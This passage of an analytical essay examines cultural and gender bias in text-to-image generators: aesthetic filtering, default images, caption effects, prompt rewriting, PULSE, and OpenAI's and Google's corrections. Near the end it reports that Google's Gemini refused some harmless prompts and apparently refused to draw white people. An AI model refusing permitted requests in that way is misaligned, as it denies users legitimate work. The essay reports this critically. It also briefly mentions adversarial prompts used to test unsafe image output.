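Greek and Roman art has the lowest median score of any department, although European academies treated it as the model of beauty for centuries. No image from Greek and Roman art, Islamic art, or the department that covers Africa and Oceania reached 6.5. At the museum's overall rate, about 21 Greek and Roman images would have, compared with nine and four for the other two departments. The Greek and Roman result is therefore the most surprising of the three, and a taste for Western art can't explain it.

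The medium of the artworks easily explains this. The 177 top images are 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, two drawings, one tempera painting and one piece of stained glass. Nearly all are flat pictures, and most show landscapes or people. The Greek and Roman department mainly holds vases, statues and other objects, and the predictor scores museum photographs of them, often taken against a plain background.

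A lower cut-off of 6 allows a comparison of objects from different cultures. In the department of European sculpture and decorative arts, 12 of 37,709 images (0.03%) scored at least 6. In Islamic art, 15 of 13,054 did (0.11%), about 3.6 times the rate. This comparison isn't clean either, because the Islamic department also holds illustrated manuscripts, which may account for its 15. But it shows that European origin does little to raise the score of a work that isn't a flat picture.

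The Japanese prints are also a problem for the imperial reading. They make up a third of the top images, and 55 of the 60 are by Hokusai or Hiroshige. Taylor and colleagues answer that Western artists have long been fascinated by "eastern" art, so a high score for Hokusai may still reflect Western taste. That is historically plausible, but if low and high scores for non-Western art both count as evidence of an imperial gaze, the museum data can't count against that reading. A fairer test would predict in advance which non-Western works should score well, such as those that Western collectors bought most eagerly in the nineteenth century.

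Some evidence of a cultural effect remains when objects are excluded. No Chinese, Indian or Persian painting scored 6.5 or higher, although the museum owns many. These are flat pictures, like the Japanese prints, but differences in realism or colour could explain the result. The museum's records list each work's medium and culture, so Taylor and colleagues could compare paintings on paper or silk from several countries without collecting new data.

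Even if medium explained every difference, the filter would still affect cultures unequally. European art would still be represented by oil paintings after the filter removed its vases, but a tradition best known for carpets, bronzes or calligraphy would lose most of its admired works. The effect also doesn't depend on the extreme cut-off. The median image in Asian, Islamic, and Greek and Roman art scored below 5, so the rule used for Stable Diffusion's first version would have removed more than half of each. The audit therefore supports a narrower claim than "imperial gaze", namely that the predictor gives higher scores to realistic flat pictures, so a filter built on it removes much of the world's art.

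### Plural scores, and the cost of being included

Taylor and colleagues argue that any single number for beauty will be deeply flawed. They think engineers should instead measure properties they can describe, such as photorealism, and say which ones they select for. AVA's makers had made a start on this in 2012 by grouping contests into 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. If engineers disclosed their criteria, an artist could choose a generator that suits their work. Companies have less reason to cooperate, since admitting that different models suit different tastes makes it harder to advertise one as the best.

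Descriptive scores would make the choice visible, but a team with ten billion images and room for one billion would still have to decide how much photorealism it wants. Labelling the filter "photorealism above 6.5" would at least make people less likely to conclude that Cubism is low-quality data.

Another approach keeps raters' tastes separate. *PAM∃LA*, by Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, pairs ratings of generated images with information about the people who gave them, so that a generator can adapt to an individual's taste instead of averaging the tastes of photographers and fantasy fans. But this adaptation comes late in the process, so a generator may adapt poorly to a taste for pictures that an earlier filter removed from its training data.

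Wider inclusion can also harm people, and Taylor and colleagues warn against treating it as the remedy. The independent artists whose pictures score highly did not agree to have them used to train generators that now compete with them for work. A filter that favours pictures of women may also help generators produce sexual images of women without their consent. The audit doesn't test that link, and Taylor and colleagues call for research on it. People in both groups might be better off if these pictures scored low.

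### What newer generators use

Some teams still use LAION's predictor. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, describe an open dataset of 103.8 million images. They began with about 2.8 billion from LAION and COYO, a similar web collection, and dropped those that scored below 5 on the predictor or had too few pixels, which left about 91 million. They then added images from other sources and trained a generator on the finished dataset alone. When they had a Qwen model label a sample of about five million images, European and North American settings dominated. They attribute this largely to the original web data. They report no comparison of the images before and after aesthetic filtering, so it is unknown how much the predictor contributed to the skew.

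The technical report *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also cites a LAION predictor, apparently the first version, which Schuhmann trained on only 5,000 ratings of generated pictures. *BlendFusion* (2026) offers LAION's predictor as an optional filter for computer-rendered scenes.

Other teams have switched to newer scorers. *JoyAI-Image* uses ArtiMuse in the later stages of training and raises the cut-off from 60 to 65 as training proceeds. *Fine-T2I* uses Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, which is separate from LAION's predictor despite its name.

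Many teams now also use preference models, which learn from people's choices between two images instead of from scores out of ten. A typical one gives each image a number $r$ and estimates the chance that a person prefers image A to image B as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This removes one weakness of LAION's ratings, since it no longer matters whether a rater is generous or severe, but it still produces a single ranking. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the model scores A about 0.85 higher, and a filter that keeps only the higher-scoring image always keeps A. The other 30% have no effect on which image is kept, much as minority readings had no effect in ImageNet's majority votes.

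The raters are also still a select group. Caldas Vianna notes that the raters for ImageReward, an early preference model from Tsinghua University, were hired through a professional company and that most had university degrees. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a scorer that its team trained on pairwise judgments by humans or models, and says that it captures "our internal criteria" for appealing and trainable images. The paper doesn't present these criteria as universal in that phrase, but its description of the scorer doesn't identify the human judges or specify how many of the judgments came from a model.

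Outsiders know even less about many commercial generators. Taylor and colleagues point out that Stability AI named LAION as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but says only that Stable Diffusion 3.5 was trained on varied data, including synthetic images and "filtered publicly available data". If the company filtered those images for beauty, outsiders can't tell whose ratings it used.

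## Default images from Stable Diffusion and later generators, and how far training captions explain them

When a prompt such as "a kitchen" names no country, the generator still has to draw a particular kitchen, and that picture is its default image. Critics often treat default images as proof that the standpoint in a training dataset remains after crawling, captioning and filtering, and appears in the pictures people see.

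Studies of generated images report that generators tend to draw Western scenes when a prompt names no place, and often draw a stereotype when it names a culture. They also report that people from the culture sometimes object that the picture shows it as an outsider would see it. A Western default or a stereotype could result simply from how many pictures of each kind the dataset holds. Only the outsider's view directly suggests that the dataset embeds a standpoint, because it depends on the social position of the people who made those pictures relative to the people in them.

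### Prompts that name no country

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate pictures of ten common things, such as a house, a wedding and a kitchen. Each person saw 80 pictures by DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, half from prompts that named no country and half from prompts that named the rater's country. Raters scored how well each picture reflected what they saw in their surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent").

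| Raters' country | No country in prompt | Country in prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Germany | 2.26 | 3.64 | 1.38 |
| Finland | 2.03 | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

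"Western" isn't quite the right word for this default, because Indian raters recognized their surroundings in it more than British or German raters did, and Greek raters scored it lowest. The scores correlated with a country's population (0.64) but not with its income per head. Some of the differences may come from how generously people in each country use a five-point scale. Measuring how much scores rose when the prompt named the country partly corrects for this, since the same people rated the pictures made with and without the name. The rise was smallest for the United States, India and South Africa, so they were closest to the default by this measure too.

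Many people in all three countries write in English, so the English captions may explain part of the pattern. They can't explain all of it, because Australia and New Zealand, which are also English-speaking, scored below average. The study also covered few poor countries. Basu and her co-authors tried to recruit in 88 countries but got enough answers in only 27, and South Africa was the only African one.

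Newer generators have a similar default. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image, on prompts about six countries. The researchers used CLIP to turn the pictures into lists of numbers and compared how these clustered. Pictures from prompts that named no country were most similar to the American ones (0.892). Chinese and Korean pictures were almost as similar to each other (0.888). The models differed little, so a generator from a Chinese company does not necessarily have a Chinese default. Indian pictures were often close to American ones, which fits the Indian ratings from 2023. However, the United States was the only Western country tested, so the results can't distinguish an American default from a European one. The test also relies on CLIP, which may miss differences that people from these countries would notice.

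Smaller studies give examples of such defaults. Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, found that FLUX.1 drew mostly white couples in Western settings for "people getting married". Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, held workshops in which 34 people made pictures with Google's Gemini app. The prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs. Most participants found this kind of default a problem, but some accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs some default, as long as it isn't always Western.

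Their answer is reasonable, because any picture of breakfast shows what some particular people eat, and a generator that draws the breakfast most common in its English captions is doing what its makers trained it to do. The default image supports the claim that this breakfast is universal only if people take it to represent breakfast in general.

### When the prompt names a culture

Naming the country raised the average rating by 1.44 points for DALL·E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion, so the generators had learned more about these countries than their default images showed. But the prompts asked for a "typical" house or wedding, which encourages stereotyped images, and raters may well have given those images higher ratings because they recognized the stereotype.

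In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) compared such pictures with those in the training dataset, LAION. They had Stable Diffusion 1.3 generate 250 pictures for each combination of a country and one of 20 subjects. They measured variety with a score that roughly counts the distinct pictures in a collection, so 100 identical pictures score 1 and 100 completely different ones score 100. Real pictures from LAION scored 2.7 times as high as the generated ones on average. The generated cars in India were old and dilapidated, although LAION's pictures of cars in India vary widely. Most of the generated pictures resembled some real picture, but they showed hardly any of the real pictures' variety.

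A stereotype in the output therefore doesn't show that the dataset contains only the stereotype. Part of the difference arises because the generated pictures were often close-ups of the subject, while web pictures show it in many settings, but that wouldn't explain why the cars were old.

The *Exposing Blindspots* test found a related pattern when prompts did not specify a period. Pictures of houses, landmarks and religious rituals tended to look traditional for most of the countries, but often looked modern for the United States and for prompts that named no country.

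Some failures are simpler than stereotyping. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tests generators on 300 cultural artifacts from 64 countries and has people who identify with each culture rate the pictures. One is banku, a Ghanaian food made from fermented dough. The prompt "banku" produced a bank, and adding "Ghana" produced a man. The generator drew food only when the prompt also called banku a type of dumpling, and a Ghanaian rater would recognize the result as a generic dumpling, not banku. The generator had evidently learned little about the dish. The hint may also have skewed the picture, because "dumpling" is an English category that fits pierogi much better than banku.

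### What has improved

Newer generators follow prompts much more accurately, but their default images have not improved as much. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on scenes that do not specify an attribute such as gender or race. A vision-language model rated from 0 to 5 how strongly each picture showed the associated stereotype.

| Generator | Pictures that matched the prompt | Average stereotype score |
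|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 77.9% | 3.22 |
| Qwen-Image | 87.5% | 3.39 |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.6% | 3.49 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 98.2% | 3.16 |

The researchers started with 4,705 scenes and kept only the 1,831 in which Qwen-Image leaned towards a stereotype, so these scores don't describe prompts in general. Most of the scenes concern gender, race or occupation, and only 35 concern nationality. Nano Banana 2 also returned no picture for about a fifth of the requests. Still, GPT Image 2 scored highest even though it wasn't used to select the scenes, so the defaults aren't limited to one model.

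Better prompt-following should help a user who notices the default and asks for something else, but it helps less when the default is strong. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's pictures from a neutral prompt showed the stereotype, explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for its opposite succeeded 54% of the time. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", every sampled picture showed a man.

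### An outsider's view

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. The participants suggested prompts, which the team ran through four generators, and each participant discussed the images for four or five prompts.

One Pakistani participant entered the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" and got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws". The participant would have wanted the markets, old frescoes and woodwork. Someone from India compared such pictures to "tourist's photos". Peshawar does have dusty streets and rickshaws, so the picture could be accurate, but the complaint is about which of the city's sights somebody thought worth showing. This complaint resembles Elliot's example of the building with steps at its entrance.

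The outsider's perspective in these images was not always Western. Bangladeshi participants found that saris looked Indian, and that pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day", which commemorates a struggle over the right to use Bengali, contained Hindi text. An Indian academic who is Dalit, a group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, pointed out that a Dalit family's Diwali looked like an upper-caste one. Pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but none of the community's songs or dances. The label "Western gaze" is too narrow for these cases, because an upper-caste Indian photographer is also an outsider to Dalit life.

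In Harding's strict sense, it is the Dalit academic who has a standpoint here, not the pictures.

The study was small, and Qadri and colleagues say that it wasn't a systematic evaluation. Participants had already discussed good and bad representation and seen Western pictures for comparison, which may have prompted them to look for an outsider's view. All the authors worked at Google, and one of them, Denton, had led the genealogy of ImageNet. A blind test would be more convincing. Residents of Peshawar could be shown a mix of generated pictures, photographs by locals and photographs by visitors, and guess whether a local or a visitor took each one. If they mostly attributed the generated pictures to visitors, the claim would no longer depend on what a focus group expected to see.

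Some evidence suggests how such a view could enter a dataset. Rege and colleagues cite an estimate that tourists took about 47% of the pictures from under-represented countries in a large Flickr collection. Basu and colleagues found that LAION's pictures of Norway mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges, while its pictures of Mexico more often involve police, the state and migrants. The captions were in English, and the subjects are roughly those of travel pages and foreign news.

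Participants in the Gemini workshops proposed another source. Pictures of children using technology showed a relaxed, museum-like setting when the prompt named no place, and rows of schoolchildren when it named Africa. The pictures reminded one participant of images distributed by the United Nations and aid organizations. Another thought they mirrored existing realities. Kiden and colleagues value this kind of effort to trace where images come from, but the resemblance doesn't establish that aid images were the source. LAION's table lists web addresses, so someone could count how many of its pictures captioned "African children" come from aid organizations' sites.

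### What captions leave unsaid

To find out whether a generator exaggerates its training data, researchers have to decide which part of the data to compare it with. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed how much depends on that choice. They studied gender in 62 occupations. If women appear in $G$ percent of the generated pictures and $T$ percent of the training pictures for an occupation, bias amplification is

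$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

In their example, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of the engineers in the images Stable Diffusion generated. The gap from an even split grew from 25 to 40 percentage points, which gives $A=40-25=15$ percentage points, so the generator seems to have made the skew much worse.

However, many captions state the person's gender, especially when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender, but only 10% of the rest. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, so its images should be compared with the 10%, and that comparison shows no amplification.

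Across all the occupations, it shrank as the comparison became fairer:

| What the researchers compared, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Short prompts with all captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Short prompts with captions that contain no gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts with the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Short prompts with similar captions that contain no gender words | 4.35 |
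| The training captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing short prompts with captions unlike them. The final figure of 0.68 is low partly because most of those captions stated a gender, and the generator nearly always drew the gender stated. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05. The result also varied with the prompt's wording, and "A portrait photo of" an occupation still showed 8.72 points of amplification after both corrections. The researchers left out occupations whose skew changed direction, such as one with mostly women in the data and mostly men in the output.

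The role of captions changes the explanation for default images, though it doesn't help a user who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten. People tend to write down what a reader wouldn't otherwise assume, which is why "female mechanic" is a more common caption than "male mechanic". Captions that don't mention gender therefore reflect what their writers took for granted, and short prompts resemble those captions. On this account, a default image is indirect evidence of a view from a particular social position, because different writers would have left out different things.

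Seshadri and colleagues studied only gender, but the same argument may apply to place. Basu and colleagues used a language model to identify the countries named in English captions from LAION, DataComp and a Google collection. Of the captions that named a place, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America. In LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%.

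More than half of the captions named no place. The share was 83% for LAION's kitchens and about 20% for its flags. The prompt "a kitchen" also names no place, so it resembles the 83%, whose locations the study couldn't determine. A shop in Ohio may write "kitchen" where a travel magazine writes "Moroccan kitchen". If that pattern is common, the captions without a place would be even more American than the rest, and the 48% would understate the skew behind the default image. None of these studies measured this, but people from several countries could check a sample of the unlabelled kitchens by judging whether they look local.

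### How a sampler can sharpen a skew

The program that uses a trained network to make pictures can also increase a skew. Most such programs use a technique called guidance. As the program removes noise from a picture, it repeatedly compares the network's predictions made with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference. Guidance makes pictures fit the prompt better but usually makes them less varied.

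Suppose that 70% of the training pictures captioned "a kitchen" show an American style and 30% show other styles. Suppose also that without a prompt the network would draw the two groups of styles equally often. In an idealized version, guidance of strength 2 squares the odds:

$$\left(\frac{70}{30}\right)^2=\frac{49}{9},\qquad \frac{49}{49+9}\approx 0.84$$

A 70/30 split in favor of American kitchens in the training data becomes about 84/16 in the generated images. The sampler adds those 14 points to a preference already in the dataset.

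The effect depends on the second assumption. If the network already drew American styles 70% of the time without a prompt, adding the word "kitchen" would not change that share, so guidance would have no difference to exaggerate and the split would stay at 70/30. Guidance therefore amplifies whatever the prompt makes more likely, including stereotypes that captions tie to a country's name.

This is only an illustration, and real generators follow the formula roughly at best. Guidance would fit the low variety that Basu and colleagues measured and could account for some of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues couldn't explain, but neither team tested it. Running the same prompts at several guidance strengths would show how much it contributes.

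### Stereotypes added before the image model

Commercial generators often have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Users usually can't switch this off, and on the companies' websites they can't see the new wording. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 for 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", in 31 combinations of language and place.

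They first measured how far each rewritten prompt was from the rewrite of the same English prompt with no country named. American prompts were closest, averaging 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and British ones came next. Finnish prompts about Finland reached 0.47. Translation might explain part of this, since the American prompts were already in English, but it can't explain all of it, because German prompts about Germany came third, ahead of English prompts about Australia and India.

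The rewriting also added the same few words to prompts on unrelated subjects. Prompts about Finland gained "snow", "pine" and "birch" even when they concerned politics or advertising, and pyramids and sombreros were added to prompts about Egypt and Mexico respectively. At least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts in the Swiss and Nordic cases. Switzerland and the Nordic countries are rich and Western, so a stereotype doesn't by itself indicate a Western view of everyone else.

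To test how rewriting prompts changes the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that do not rewrite prompts themselves. The rewritten prompts produced kangaroos and outback scenes for Australia, and pubs and cobblestones for Britain, none of which were distinctive of pictures from the original prompts. India was a partial exception, because the models already drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. This main test covered four countries and used only English prompts.

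Many of these stereotypes therefore came from a language model that learned mostly from text. Critics who find pyramids in DALL·E 3's pictures of Egypt can't assume that the image dataset put them there. The studies of Stable Diffusion avoid this problem because researchers can run the model without a prompt rewriter. Even in the commercial systems, rewriting explains only part of the result, since only 33% to 46% of the things that distinguished a place in their pictures were also distinctive in the rewritten prompts.

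### Changing the training data

All the comparisons so far take the training dataset as given. An experiment that changes only the data gives better evidence of cause. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as nudity and violence, and then generated 10,000 pictures with each version. Of the prompts, 1,000 were ordinary and 9,000 were adversarial, written to elicit unsafe pictures.

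| Unsafe share of about 8 million training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The content of the training data clearly affected the output. But the model still produced unsafe pictures when its training data contained no images the filter had flagged, and stricter filtering lowered the rate of unsafe pictures only to 13.6%. The model can apparently combine harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures. The text encoder also affects the output, since replacing it with one trained for safety cut the rate to 9.6%.

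Friedrich and colleagues describe the rise in unsafe images, from 1.2% of the training data to 20.6% of the outputs, as a 17-fold amplification. This comparison has the problem Seshadri and colleagues identified, because nine in ten prompts were for unsafe content, while most training captions didn't describe any. With ordinary prompts, the same model produced unsafe images 0.9% of the time, slightly less than their share of the training data.

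The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a training set of 8 million images and 26.2% in a set of 1 million. Some of this probably carries over to pictures of a culture. If it does, collecting ten times as many pictures with the same mix of viewpoints would do little to change how the generator depicts that culture.

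The finding that the share of nudes in a dataset doesn't affect images from ordinary prompts is harder to apply to culture. A picture of a kitchen can contain no nudity, but the kitchen has to resemble those of some place. The share of American kitchens in the dataset could therefore affect how kitchens look by default.

Nudity and sexual content in the outputs rose with the share of unsafe training images, but hate and humiliation, which depend on how a viewer interprets a scene, showed no clear trend. By analogy, more pictures of banku should teach a generator what banku looks like. More pictures of Ghana are less certain to remove an outsider's view of the country, which depends on what the photographer selected and how. The analogy is loose, and the main experiment used training images made by other generators.

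Researchers could test the outsider's view in the same way, by training one model on residents' photographs of their own cities and an identical model on visitors' photographs of the same cities, with equal numbers of pictures and captions in the same style. Residents would then rate the results without knowing which model produced them. Friedrich and colleagues trained their models on eight graphics processors, so a university could afford the experiment.

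## PULSE, DALL·E 2, Gemini and whether rebalancing is enough

If the proportions in a training dataset affect the generated pictures, engineers could try to correct the pictures by changing those proportions. AI researchers argued publicly about this idea in June 2020, after a program called PULSE turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp portrait of a white man. OpenAI and Google later built versions of the correction into their products, which required them to decide what the right proportions were.

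### How PULSE picked a face

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that sharpens small, blurry pictures of faces. At its largest enlargement, it turns 16 by 16 pixels into 1,024 by 1,024, so it must produce 4,096 pixels for each one it receives. A vast number of different faces shrink to the same 16 by 16 picture. Earlier programs worked by minimizing their average error, which pushed them towards a blurry average of all those faces. PULSE looks for a single realistic face instead.

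It gets its faces from StyleGAN, a generator that researchers at Nvidia had trained on portraits from Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a face $G(z)$. PULSE starts from a random list, shrinks the resulting face and compares it with the blurry input $I$. It then adjusts the numbers up to 100 times, looking for a face that satisfies

$$\lVert \mathrm{shrink}(G(z))-I\rVert_p^p\le\epsilon$$

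where $\epsilon$ is a small allowed error. Any face that passes this test counts as correct, whoever is in the photograph. Skin colour doesn't settle the matter either, since a brownish pixel can come from dark skin in bright light or from light skin in dim light.

The result therefore depends heavily on which faces StyleGAN tends to generate. Menon and colleagues cite a study in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces represented white people and 10.1% Black people. If a blurry picture matched the same fraction of each group, about seven white faces would match it for every Black one. A program that chose at random among these matches would return a white face 88% of the time, even if the photograph showed a Black man.

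The team tested three other explanations. Searching a different region of StyleGAN's latent space and trying many more random starting points made no apparent difference. The third possibility was that PULSE often failed to find any match for people of colour. It found one for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, and white faces had the second-lowest rate of the seven groups tested. The team concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN. In a statement quoted in The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), they called it "likely inherited from the dataset" but allowed for other causes.

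The artist Mario Klingemann blamed PULSE's search instead. Using the same generator and the same picture of Obama, he started from different random points and got more varied faces, including more that weren't white. His result seems to contradict the team's own test, but a few faces made from one photograph can't show whether the search or the training data was responsible. The 72.6% figure can't either, because it describes the faces StyleGAN generates, not the Flickr portraits it was trained on.

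### LeCun, Gebru and two different questions

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He attributed PULSE's white faces to the mainly white Flickr portraits, and predicted that "everyone will look African" if the same system is trained on a dataset from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, answered in a tweet preserved in the AI Incident Database: "You can’t just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

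LeCun replied that he wasn't making that reduction. In a thread reproduced by the online magazine The Gradient, he listed five sources of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its training objective and how people deploy it. He still held that in PULSE's case the bias clearly came from the data. He also asked for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion, which several researchers criticized as policing the tone of a Black woman who was an expert on the subject. Gebru then withdrew from the exchange.

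LeCun's prediction about Senegal was a thought experiment, but it is very probably right. The system he imagined would have the same fault in reverse, since it would make white people look African. He suggested showing the network each category equally often during training, and another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, pointed out that this is itself a choice about the algorithm. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even with data on the whole American population, the choice of error measure would affect how many faces came out white. That general point holds, because adding a minority shifts the average, while the median of a mostly white population stays white. But the example may have had the effect backwards, since it predicted more Black faces if training targeted the median instead of the average.

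Gebru's claim was about harm, not about why one face came out white. Suppose police put a blurred still from a security camera through a perfectly balanced version of PULSE. It would still return an invented face, though perhaps one of the right race. That might do more harm, because officers could find the picture more convincing and look for somebody who resembles it.

Better proportions in the training data also wouldn't have made anyone check PULSE before releasing it. Menon and colleagues had evaluated it on a standard set of celebrity portraits and noticed the bias on faces outside that set. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that the failure to test for this was "astounding". Menon and his colleagues called implicit biases "systemic issues" and added a section on bias to their paper.

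*Lines of Sight*, two of whose authors worked on Gebru's team, takes her side. It objects that if every failure has to be fixed with more data, only companies that already hold enormous amounts of it can make a model fair. It also points out that collecting the missing faces can do harm, as when IBM took millions of pictures from Flickr for a more diverse dataset without asking the people in them. LeCun was probably right about most of what happened to Obama's photograph, but it doesn't follow that changing the data would be enough, or that companies can change it without wronging anyone.

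### How OpenAI's filter removed women

OpenAI later found that filtering a dataset can skew it. Before training DALL·E 2, which it released in 2022, it removed sexual and violent images from a collection of hundreds of millions. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI preferred removing harmless images to missing harmful ones, so the filters removed about 5% of the collection, most of which broke no rule. OpenAI then trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men.

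OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased. It counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common beforehand, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 47.8% of their combined uses, which is too small a change to explain the results for executives. The filter may have affected pictures of executives more strongly, or guidance may have amplified a small difference, but OpenAI gives no separate count for executives.

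It corrected the proportions by making some of the remaining images count for more:

1. Sample equally from the full and the filtered collection, and train a classifier to guess which one an image came from.
2. Use the classifier to estimate, for each image $x$ that survived the filter, the probability that it came from the full collection.
3. Divide that probability by the probability that it came from the filtered collection. This gives the image's weight $w(x)$.
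4. Multiply the image's error by $w(x)$ during training.

An image with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, as if it were in the dataset four times. OpenAI gives the example of a collection that is half cats and half dogs. A filter that removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs leaves two cats for every dog, and counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance.

The method works because the classifier saw equal numbers from both collections, so its odds equal the ratio of how common such an image is in each. If $p_u$ and $p_f$ are the frequencies in the unfiltered and filtered collections, and $\ell(x)$ is the training error on an image,

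$$\sum_x p_f(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x p_f(x)\,\frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}\,\ell(x)=\sum_x p_u(x)\,\ell(x)$$

The model then trains as though nobody had filtered the data. The equation fails for images that the filter removed completely, because $p_f$ is zero for them and no weight can restore them.

The classifier also has to be fairly crude. A perfect one would learn the filter, give every surviving image the same weight (about 0.95 if the filter removed 5%), and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model to detect broad kinds of picture that had become rarer. How CLIP grouped pictures thus helped determine which surviving images were given more weight to compensate for the missing ones.

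After reweighting, the drops of 14% and 6% became a drop of 1% and a rise of 1%. OpenAI's post reverses the order of "man" and "woman" when it repeats the figures, so it is unclear which word became more frequent. The retrained generator also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had seen bias.

OpenAI used reweighting only to bring the filtered data closer to the unfiltered collection. A model trained on that collection already produced more images of male than female executives, and OpenAI said that fixing this original bias was beyond the scope of the work. Reweighting is also better at restoring how often a group appears than what its pictures show. If the filter had removed most pictures of women swimming, the remaining pictures of women would count for more, but few of them would show swimmers.

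For DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI also loosened the filter. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* again attributes the loss of images of women to sexualized web imagery and to biases the classifier may have learned. The looser filter enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women. Unlike reweighting, it keeps pictures that the stricter filter would have removed.

### Diversity for every prompt

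Reweighting left the web's own skew in place. Traylor's *No quick fix* (NBC News, 2022) reports that in OpenAI's own examples, "a builder" produced only men and "a flight attendant" only women. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a further technique in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It was applied outside the training data whenever a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, so that images would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world’s population". After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

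That figure measures whether people noticed variety, and pictures could seem varied without coming close to matching the world's population. More than a third of people live in India or China, so a generator that met the stated target would draw "a firefighter" as Indian or Chinese more than a third of the time. NBC News also reported that Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, found the updated system less accurate at following his prompts.

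Google had a much more public failure in February 2024. About three weeks after its Gemini app began drawing people, users started sharing its pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers. Users were also angry that the app apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Google paused the feature on 22 February, according to Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Fortune, 2024).

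Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the decision the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), he said Google had tuned the app to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless prompts. He said Google had never intended it to refuse to draw any particular group.

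A skewed training dataset is an unlikely explanation for the soldiers. Pictures of the German army from the 1940s overwhelmingly show white men, so a model that followed them would have drawn white men. The error came from a correction that suited prompts for football players, but Google had failed to restrict it to prompts of that kind. Prompt rewriting can also produce strange pictures that the dataset does not explain.

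### Measuring overcorrection

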